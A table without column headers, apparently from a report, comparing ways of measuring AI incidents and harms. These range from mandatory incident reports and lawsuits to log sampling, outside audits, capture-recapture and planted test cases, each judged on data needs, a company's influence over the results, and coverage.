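| Mandatory AI incident reports | No, but most need serious harm | Rarely | Somewhat, by how it reads the threshold | Only the gravest cases |
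| Lawsuits and verdicts | Yes | No | Yes, by settling or using arbitration | A small share of cases |
| Insurance claims | Usually | Yes, in the Waymo study | Somewhat, by disputing liability | Yes, where someone may be liable |
| Driverless crash rates | No | Yes, if the company publishes mileage | Somewhat, since it supplies the data | Yes, but only crashes |
| Random samples of logs | No | Yes | Yes, unless an outsider draws the sample | Yes, where logs exist |
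| Independent tests | No | Yes, as the number of runs | Somewhat, by limiting access | No |
| Outside audits | No | Sometimes | Somewhat, by limiting what auditors see | Sometimes |
| Investigations of known events | Often, for one to begin | Rarely | Somewhat, if it holds the evidence | Yes, but very few cases |
| Capture-recapture | Depends on the lists | No | As much as it can shape the lists | As far as the lists do |
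| Planted test cases | No | Yes, as the number planted | Yes, if it plants easy ones | They measure noticing, not misbehaviour |
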